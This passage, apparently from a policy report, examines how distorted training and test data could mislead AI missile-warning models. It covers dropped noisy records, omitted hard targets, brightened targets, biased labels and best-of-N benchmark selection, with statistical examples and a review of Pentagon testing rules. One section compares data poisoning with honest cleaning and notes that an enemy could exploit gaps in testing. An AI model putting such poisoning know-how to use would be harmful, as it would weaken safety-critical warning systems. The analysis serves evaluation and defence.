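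Developers can fill these gaps with as many simulated examples as they want. A Space Force laboratory that adapts commercial AI for military use starts by training systems on synthetic data, according to Autonomy Global's *Humans and Machines, A Match Made In and For the Heavens*. *Training robust anomaly detection using ML-Enhanced simulations* (2020), a paper from the contractor ASRC, argues that simulation is often the only secure way for government users to generate enough data for unusual models. ASRC had a commercial interest in this claim because it was developing systems to supply synthetic data, but the argument is reasonable for events that rarely or never happen.

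Simulated images may differ from real ones in ways their makers didn't notice. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) notes that infrared detectors trained only on synthetic images often do worse on real ones, so it trains detectors mainly on synthetic scenes and then adjusts them with a small number of real images. The size of the problem may be different for missile warning, because a missile plume seen from orbit is very different from a drone seen from the ground. But the same remedy needs at least a few real examples, which developers have for an Iranian missile barrage but not for a large nuclear attack.

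Exercises also supply data on how crews respond. When the BBC's *'Sparring in space'* reported from the warning room in Colorado, a crew was practicing its response to an Iranian launch. Recordings of such drills could teach a model which alerts experienced operators trust. They add little about what missiles look like, because someone invented the attack on the screen, and the model would learn that person's idea of an attack. Real events can improve these scenarios. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Even Better'* reports that after April 2024 the crews used what they had learned to build new ones for training.

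### Launches that no program office staged

The strongest objection to comparing missile-warning data with interceptor tests is that some of the data was recorded during real attacks. In the tests, an American program office chose the target, the decoys, the time of day and the route. It had no such control over Iran's attacks in 2024. Iran decided how many missiles to fire and when, and it had no reason to help American satellites perform well.

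In 2024, the 11th Space Warning Squadron reported, on average, about as many launches every three days as the midcourse program flew intercept tests in 25 years. Defects in a few staged flights would matter much less in a collection that large.

Real attacks have also served as trials of warning software. The squadron was evaluating FORGE when Iran attacked in April 2024, and its commander said her team had "put it to the test under literal fire". SpaceWar reports that operators tried out part of FORGE on real events alongside the older system. The 2026 war with Iran has provided more launches. General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said in April that American space systems were detecting them quickly (Combs, 2026, *No one can hear you screen*).

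The objection is convincing for detecting launches and recognizing familiar missiles. It also applies to many causes of false alarms, since the satellites detect so many fires and explosions. It is much weaker after the engines stop. A model that tracks warheads through space has to solve the same discrimination problem as a kill vehicle, and thousands of recorded plumes don't help it identify which coasting object is the warhead.

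People still have incentives to report success even when a launch is real. The squadron's award nomination claimed that its work had increased on-time warning by 69 percent. In an official profile, Ayre credits a missile-warning officer with "a 74 percent reduction across 150 missile defense engagements" but does not say what fell by 74 percent. The people who run a warning system can't stage an enemy's attack, but they can choose which results to publish and which recordings to keep as examples.

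### The attack that nobody has recorded

The main reply to the objection is that no satellite has ever observed a large nuclear attack, so training examples of the event that matters most have to come from tests, simulation or judgment.

A large attack would differ from the archive in more than the number of missiles. The average number of plumes visible at once is

plumes in view = launches per minute × burn time in minutes

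If 2,700 launches were spread evenly over a year and each missile burned for three minutes, an average of about 0.015 plumes would be visible at a time, so nearly every plume would appear alone. But real launches come in clusters, and Iran's attacks were the main case in which many plumes appeared together. If 200 missiles took off over ten minutes and each burned for a minute and a half, about 30 plumes would be visible at a time. Gebara testified that China had probably loaded more than 100 missile silos. If it fired 100 of those missiles within one minute, all 100 plumes would be visible together. The Iranian recordings don't cover that part of the world or that type of missile.

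The sensors might not be working normally either. Hays writes that China is deploying weapons that threaten the satellites that American nuclear command depends on. An enemy planning a large attack might use such weapons first, and a model trained mostly on data from a full set of satellites would then have to work with gaps in that data.

Satellites have recorded plenty of individual missile launches, and engineers could combine the real plumes into an artificial barrage to represent a large attack. This would probably be better than simulating everything, but they would still have to assume how many missiles the attack includes, how closely spaced they are, how many fail and whether the enemy tries to deceive the sensors.

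The real record has a limit even for false alarms. If serious false alarms occur independently and at a steady average rate, a model that has gone T years without one could still, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, produce up to about

3 / T

a year. Two clean years are compatible with three false alarms every two years. Even if engineers could replay all 56 years of satellite recordings and the model never raised a serious false alarm, the true rate could still be one every 19 years. For a nuclear-armed country that might launch on warning, that is far too many.

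Developers can teach a model to detect a missile launch using mostly real events. To teach it to recognize the start of a large nuclear attack, they depend on assumptions about the enemy, as the planners of the intercept tests did when they chose decoys. The comparison with interceptor tests is therefore weak for launch detection and much stronger for recognizing a large attack. A program office that writes the scenarios for its own system has the same reason as the test planners to keep them manageable.

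There appears to be no public evidence that anyone has trained a warning model on distorted test data. This is only mildly reassuring, because developers rarely disclose their training data. Space Systems Command, for example, names none for its proposed missile-identification tool. For now, the danger is an inference from how earlier programs handled their tests.

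## How distorted test data would change a warning model, and which checks would catch it

An analyst can work out how a given flaw in the training data would change a warning model, even without access to that data. Past missile-defense tests provide four flaws to consider. The contractors in the 1997 sensor test based their ranking on about a third of a noisy recording. The planners of later intercept tests left out the decoys that most resembled a warhead, and the Army made its 1984 target easier to see. In several programs, the people who judged the tests needed them to succeed.

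### Dropping the noisy records

Let x stand for a sensor recording and y for its correct label, such as "launch" or "forest fire". If engineers keep only some of their recordings, a model trained on these learns from the distribution

p(x,y | kept) = p(x,y) × p(kept | x,y) / p(kept)

How common a kind of event is in the training data equals how common it really is, times the chance that engineers keep a recording of it, divided by the share of all recordings they keep. If they keep every kind of event equally often, the last two quantities cancel, and the training data is smaller but has the same mix of events as reality. If they keep noisy fires half as often as the average recording, noisy fires are half as common in the training data as in reality. Statisticians call this sample selection bias, and *Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* (2019) warns that ignoring it can badly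 damage a model's output.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A warning model raises a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 harmless events in the third of the data that engineers kept. On the noisy two-thirds that they dropped, its false-alarm rate is 200 times as high, or 2 percent. Over all the events, the rate is

(1/3 × 0.0001) + (2/3 × 0.02) ≈ 0.013

or about 1.3 percent. If the satellites record 1,000 harmless events a year, the developers expect 0.1 false alarms a year, which is one a decade. The crew gets about 13 a year.

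Nobody in this example lied about the 1 in 10,000 figure, and testing the model on more of the kept data would only confirm it. The number of false alarms depends on how often noise occurs in real use, which may be less often than in a recording from a faulty sensor. But even if only a tenth of real events were noisy, the crew would get about two false alarms a year, roughly 20 times as many as the developers expected.

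Engineers can have a good reason to drop noisy data. If the finished system also filters out noisy signals, the model never has to handle them, and the rate of 1 in 10,000 holds. But the system then gives no answer for two-thirds of the events in the example, and its users need to know that.

The harm also depends on how the engineers decide what to drop. For one particular signal x, the formula becomes

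p(y | x, kept) = p(y | x) × p(kept | x,y) / p(kept | x)

If engineers choose which recordings to keep by looking only at the signal, for instance by discarding everything recorded while the detector was too warm, then for a given signal the chance of keeping a recording doesn't depend on its label. The two "kept" terms are equal, so the probability of each label given that signal is unchanged, but the model gets no training examples of some signals.

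The data becomes misleading if the engineers also consider the label, or whether the software got the answer right, when deciding what to discard. In another invented case, 100 launches and 100 fires produce the same signal. The engineers keep all the launches but discard 80 of the fires as bad data. The model trains on 100 launches and 20 fires, so it learns that this signal means a launch 83 percent of the time, when the true figure is 50 percent.

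Statisticians can partly correct for such a selection. *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias* (2021) weights each record by the overall probability of being kept, divided by the probability of keeping a record with the same features and label. Kinds of records that were rarely kept therefore count for more. If engineers kept a third of all recordings but only 1 in 100 of the noisiest, each noisy recording they kept would get a weight of about 33, and a few odd ones could dominate the training. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the errors can become excessively large when the selection is severe. The method also requires knowing how likely each kind of recording was to be kept, which is hard to reconstruct if the engineers have no list of what they dropped.

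### Leaving out the hard targets

Weighting cannot correct for kinds of examples that had no chance of being selected. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) explicitly assumes that every object in the population has some chance of selection. A balloon that closely matched the warhead had almost no chance of selection for the intercept tests, because planners kept choosing other balloons.

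A typical classifier divides 100 percent of its confidence among the labels it was trained on. If its developers train it on warheads with a brightness of about 10 units and balloons with a brightness of about 60, it will probably draw the line near 35. A balloon with a brightness of 12 is far on the warhead side of that line, so the classifier may label it a warhead with near certainty. Unless the developers have added a way to flag unfamiliar objects, nothing in the output shows that the training data contained no dim balloons.

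The hard examples for a warning model might be a missile whose engines burn unusually briefly, or a hundred launches in a minute. The archive of real launches contains few or none of these, so someone in the program has to decide which to simulate. Leaving out the attacks that the model handles badly would raise its score, just as removing decoys made a hit more likely.

It can still be sensible to start with easy cases, as the Welch panel advised for the intercept tests, but it becomes a problem if the hard cases are never brought back. Another thousand ordinary launches would not make up for their absence, because they would reduce uncertainty only about ordinary launches.

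### Making the targets easier to see

In 1984, the Army changed the target before the sensor recorded it. The selection formula does not describe this case, because nobody had to drop a recording. A model trained on such a flight would learn from complete and accurate recordings of an object that an enemy would never fly.

Suppose a sensor's background signal averages 0, with a typical spread of 1 unit. The test targets average 10 units with the same spread, so a model trained on them sets its threshold near 5. In this hypothetical case, the model misses fewer than one in a million test targets and mistakes background for a target just as rarely. If real targets are half as bright, averaging 5 units, the model misses half of them.

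The model's false-alarm rate stays the same, because it depends only on the background. A crew could run the model for years in peacetime, see hardly any false alarms, and conclude that it was excellent.

Most of the launches that warning satellites observe are foreign, so an American program office can't brighten them. This distortion would more likely enter through simulation, when an engineer has to estimate how bright a new foreign missile's plume will be. An estimate that is too bright has the same effect on the model as a brightened target on the test range.

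Disclosure would remove much of the problem. If the records include how much brighter the target was, engineers can dim it in software, restore realistic noise levels and retrain the model.

### Labels from people who need a success

The organizers of a staged test know what they launched, but after a real event someone has to determine whether the model's alert was correct, which is sometimes difficult.

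Suppose a model raises 100 alerts. Investigators confirm that 80 were launches and 12 were false alarms, but they cannot agree on the other eight. If the team counts those eight as launches, 88 percent of the alerts were correct. The figure is 87 percent if the team leaves them out and 80 percent if it counts them as false alarms. Each choice is defensible, so a team whose budget depends on the figure can report 88 percent without inventing any results.

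The damage is greater when developers retrain the model on those labels. The eight doubtful signals enter the training data as launches, so the next version is more likely to sound the alarm for similar signals. If the same team labels the test data, the new version also scores higher for repeating the team's mistake.

Biased labels can also make a model miss real launches. An office that fears public embarrassment over false alarms may label doubtful launches as fires, and a model trained on those labels will learn to do the same.

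Boeing made a comparable choice in prose when it called a malfunctioning sensor's performance "excellent". A reader could ask for the evidence behind that word, as GAO did. In a training set, the same kind of judgment may appear only as the label "launch" beside a file number, and the training procedure uses the label without checking whether it is right.

### What twenty clean tests can establish

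A small number of tests on the finished model can't rule out such flaws. By the same arithmetic as for Golden Dome's targets, 20 independent tests without a failure still allow a failure rate as high as about 14 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. It takes about 300 such tests to bring that limit below 1 percent.

Even this modest conclusion holds only if the tests resemble real use. A model that never fails in quiet conditions but fails half the time in noisy ones would pass 20 out of 20 tests in quiet conditions, and running more quiet tests would not reveal the problem. If noisy conditions make up two-thirds of real use, the model would fail a third of the time in service, more than double the supposed limit of 14 percent.

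The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. One reason it gives is that a model's output depends on its training data in complex ways, which makes it hard to generalize from particular tests.

### Honest data and poisoned data

Data poisoning and data cleaning could produce exactly the same warning model. An enemy agent who wanted the model to overlook dim missiles could delete the dim examples from its training data, and a developer who thought those examples too noisy to be useful could delete the same files.

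The usual defenses against poisoning, however, would catch only the agent. In May 2025 the NSA, CISA, FBI and foreign security agencies issued joint guidance, *AI Data Security* (2025). A summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance* (2025), lists the three main risks it covers: weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, in which real data gradually stops resembling the training data. The safeguards include encryption, digital signatures and records of where data came from, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), which also published the guidance.

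To sign a recording digitally, a computer condenses it into a short fingerprint and locks the fingerprint with a secret key. If anyone later changes a single reading, the fingerprint no longer matches, which makes signing a strong defense against tampering. But an authentic recording of an artificially bright target still passes the check, as does every file left in a collection after engineers have removed two-thirds of the files. Labels can be signed too, which proves who assigned them, but a wrong label will still pass.

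Signatures would be more useful for detecting omissions if the sensor's computer numbered each recording as it arrived and signed the complete list, so that any gaps would show up later. A reviewer in 1997 could then have seen at once that the sensor had collected about 54 seconds of signals and that the ranking covered far fewer, although the list would not have shown why.

Security can also conflict with checks for honesty. Letting fewer people handle the training data gives an enemy fewer chances to corrupt it, but a distortion introduced inside the program will probably remain until someone outside the program sees the data.

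*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Pentagon's main rulebook for realistic tests of AI, defines data poisoning as a type of attack, but it also tells testers to plan for "inadvertent or malicious data poisoning". The inadvertent kind is close to the distortions described here. An enemy could also exploit these distortions without tampering with any data. If it learned that a program's tests left out short-burning missiles, it could guess where the model is weak.

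### Choosing the best score on Chatbot Arena

AI companies have already shown how selective reporting can distort an evaluation. Chatbot Arena is a public website that scores and ranks AI models using votes from people who pick the better of two anonymous models' answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models.

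This inflates scores because each one is partly luck. If a company tests N versions and reports the highest score, the expected result is

E[highest of N scores] > E[any one score]

for any N above 1, even if all the versions are equally good.

To measure this, the researchers secretly submitted the same model twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so the 17-point gap is within the range chance would normally produce. If those margins are the usual 95 percent intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score, on average, about 22 points above its true score.

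They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and a company should release its better version. But if the company picks the version with the higher score, that score is no longer a fair estimate of the version's quality, and the company would need a fresh test to get one.

Singh and colleagues tested how a model changes when its training data resembles the test. As they raised the share of Arena data in the training mixture from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but its gains on other tasks were limited. If developers tuned a warning model on one family of simulated attacks, it could likewise improve on those attacks but much less on others.

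The study has weaknesses, though its experiment with identical copies does not depend on them. Eight of its 13 authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Its simulated gains are inconsistent, at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 for 20 versions in another. The researchers never saw the scores of Meta's private versions, so they could not say how much Meta had gained.

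TRW chose among the seconds of one recording in 1997, rather than among 27 models, but in both cases the people reporting the result chose it after seeing alternatives that their readers could not see. The Arena was much easier to investigate than a military warning model would be. The researchers analyzed about two million votes, most of them from public sources, and outsiders have no comparable record for a warning model.

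### Matching a check to each distortion

No single check would catch all four distortions. For each one, the table lists the check most likely to expose it and the nearest requirement in the Pentagon's manual.

| Distortion | Most useful check | Nearest requirement in the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy records dropped | Rules for discarding data fixed before the test, and all raw data kept | A written account of how developers prepared the data, and of its limitations |
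| Hard targets left out | Test data that the developers never see | An independent test set that includes unfamiliar examples |
| Targets made easier to see | Reference data held by a government body outside the program | Datasets that "should be operationally representative" |
| Labels from people who need a success | Independent reprocessing from the raw data | Testers' access to training data, labels and model details |

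The manual took effect in December 2024, and its stated scope includes missile defense. It focuses on models that learn from labeled examples, which is how a warning model would probably learn to recognize launches. It does not cover generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, so a tool that used a chatbot-like model to summarize warning data would fall at least partly outside it.

Its strongest provision is the independent test set, which testers keep in addition to the ordinary test set they share with developers. Developers never receive the independent set, and none of its examples may appear in any of their data. It must represent real operations, allow for erroneous inputs and include conditions that the training data lacks. It should also use existing scenarios, such as those the Pentagon prepares for defense planning, which makes it harder for a program office to design an easy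 test for its own model.

This would have improved on the 1998 review of TRW's software, when the Pentagon's scientists received the same processed third of the signals that TRW had used. But the program manager helps to appoint the "trusted agent" who maintains the test data. The independent set may also be partly or wholly simulated, so it can reflect the developers' assumptions about the enemy. Under the manual, developers may repeat the training until the model reaches its required scores, which risks the best-of-N problem from Chatbot Arena. The hidden set corrects for this the first time it is used, but becomes less effective each time developers learn their score and try again.

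The rules on discarded data are weaker. Programs must document how they prepared their datasets, and testers must get the training data and its metadata. But the manual does not explicitly require programs to keep recordings they decided not to use, although it refers to a separate instruction on general data management. An auditor who receives only the finished dataset cannot examine what was left out, much like the scientists of 1998.

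Setting the rules for excluding data before a test would make an honest exclusion easier to defend. Before the 1997 flight, Boeing and TRW could have written that they would discard all signals until the detectors' temperature had settled, and stop using the data once the image began to streak by a stated amount. Engineers can't foresee every fault, so they should be free to depart from such rules if they report the results under both the original rules and the changed ones.

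An intelligence agency is a better custodian of reference data than the program office. Government ownership alone would not make the data independent, because the program office is part of the government too. The agency's staff could measure a target's brightness before the flight and compare it with their estimate for the enemy's missile. The program would have to explain any difference before anyone trained a model on the recording of the flight, though a difference would not prove misconduct.

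### Strict rules and a preference for speed

The manual and the guidebook seem to be current. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists major updates up to April 2026 and shows no newer guide to testing AI. But higher-level orders have made it less certain that programs will follow the manual or the guidebook.

In January 2026, Hegseth sent the whole Pentagon an AI strategy for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where the department wants to eliminate "blockers" (Department of War, 2026). It creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and it tells staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*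 reports a speech in which Hegseth said, "we are blowing up these barriers".

The law requires operational testing, and the board can't waive that. But the details that matter here, such as the hidden test set, are in a department manual, so the board could probably waive many of them. None of these sources shows that it has done so for a warning system.

The strategy now requires any office that refuses a data request from the Pentagon's chief AI office to justify the refusal within seven days. Developers of warning models have complained that agencies keep sensor data to themselves, and this rule could give them and their testers more of it.

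Later orders call for both faster deployment and better testing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, covers AI across the national security agencies. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, it gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to develop standard testing methods. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* also describes plans for independent evaluation and a dedicated test range.

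The War on the Rocks commentary *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* objects that the memorandum doesn't assign this work to an office or direct money to it. It also says the Pentagon relies too much on benchmarks that the vendors provide.

In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for a system that could test any vendor's AI model, including under simulated battlefield stress. The results should make clear what counts as a good score, according to *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026). The government would define the benchmarks, which should be hard to game, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*. These requirements address the problems of undefined success and hand-picked scores, but they describe what the Pentagon wanted to buy, not a tool that testers already had.

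There is little evidence about actual practice. On October 14, 2026, GAO published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and 10 are too few to represent 300. The staff shortages are harder to excuse. The division that helps to teach these principles was authorized to hire 10 people but had filled only three posts by February. The testing office, which must approve exceptions to the manual for the programs it oversees, had lost roughly half its staff the year before.

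### What the checks would cost

Reprocessing old data can be cheap. Nichols's unfinished analysis of the 1997 flight would have cost about $50,000, or 0.05 percent of the flight's reported cost. A modern warning model would need more computing power, but replaying stored recordings still costs far less than launching a new target.

AI developers keep retraining their models, and each new version needs new test evidence. Federal News Network's *Study finds major shortcomings in Air Force processes to test AI technologies* (2023) reports that the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found in 2023 that the Air Force could not yet test AI as rigorously as its other weapons, partly because its testing ends when a weapon enters service. If a program retrained its model every month and required 300 clean tests each time, it would need 3,600 a year. It could replay that many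 recordings in software, but it could not afford that many test flights.

Data rights are another expense. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon often cannot train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts with vendors do not secure the rights. A program office that wants raw recordings and discarded files will pay less if it asks for them before signing, because afterward the contractor can set the price.

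Involving testers early would help with this. GAO recommended 13 changes to weapon testing, including that the Pentagon require programs to involve testers in their acquisition strategies. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

Secrecy mainly slows outside review. A new engineer waits most of a year for a security clearance, and approval of a classified computing facility can take more than two years, according to War on the Rocks. A program that waits until its model is finished to look for outside reviewers will face a long delay or go without them. Each extra reviewer also slightly raises the risk of a leak, and a list of the conditions in which a warning model fails would be valuable to an enemy. That is a good reason to use few reviewers, but a few cleared people from outside the program could do most of the checking.

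Delaying a new model is also dangerous if it really does recognize launches sooner, because crews have slower warning during every month of testing. One compromise is to run the model on live data alongside the existing system without letting it sound an alarm, much as operators tried out part of the FORGE software. In the invented example with 13 false alarms a year, a six-month trial would produce about seven, so the crew would almost certainly discover that the promised rate of one a decade was wrong.

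A trial of this kind would reveal much less about whether the model would miss launches in a large attack, because no such attack is likely to occur during the trial. The testers would have to use the hidden test set to check for those misses, and the result would depend on whether the people who built the set were willing to include attacks that the model might fail to recognize.
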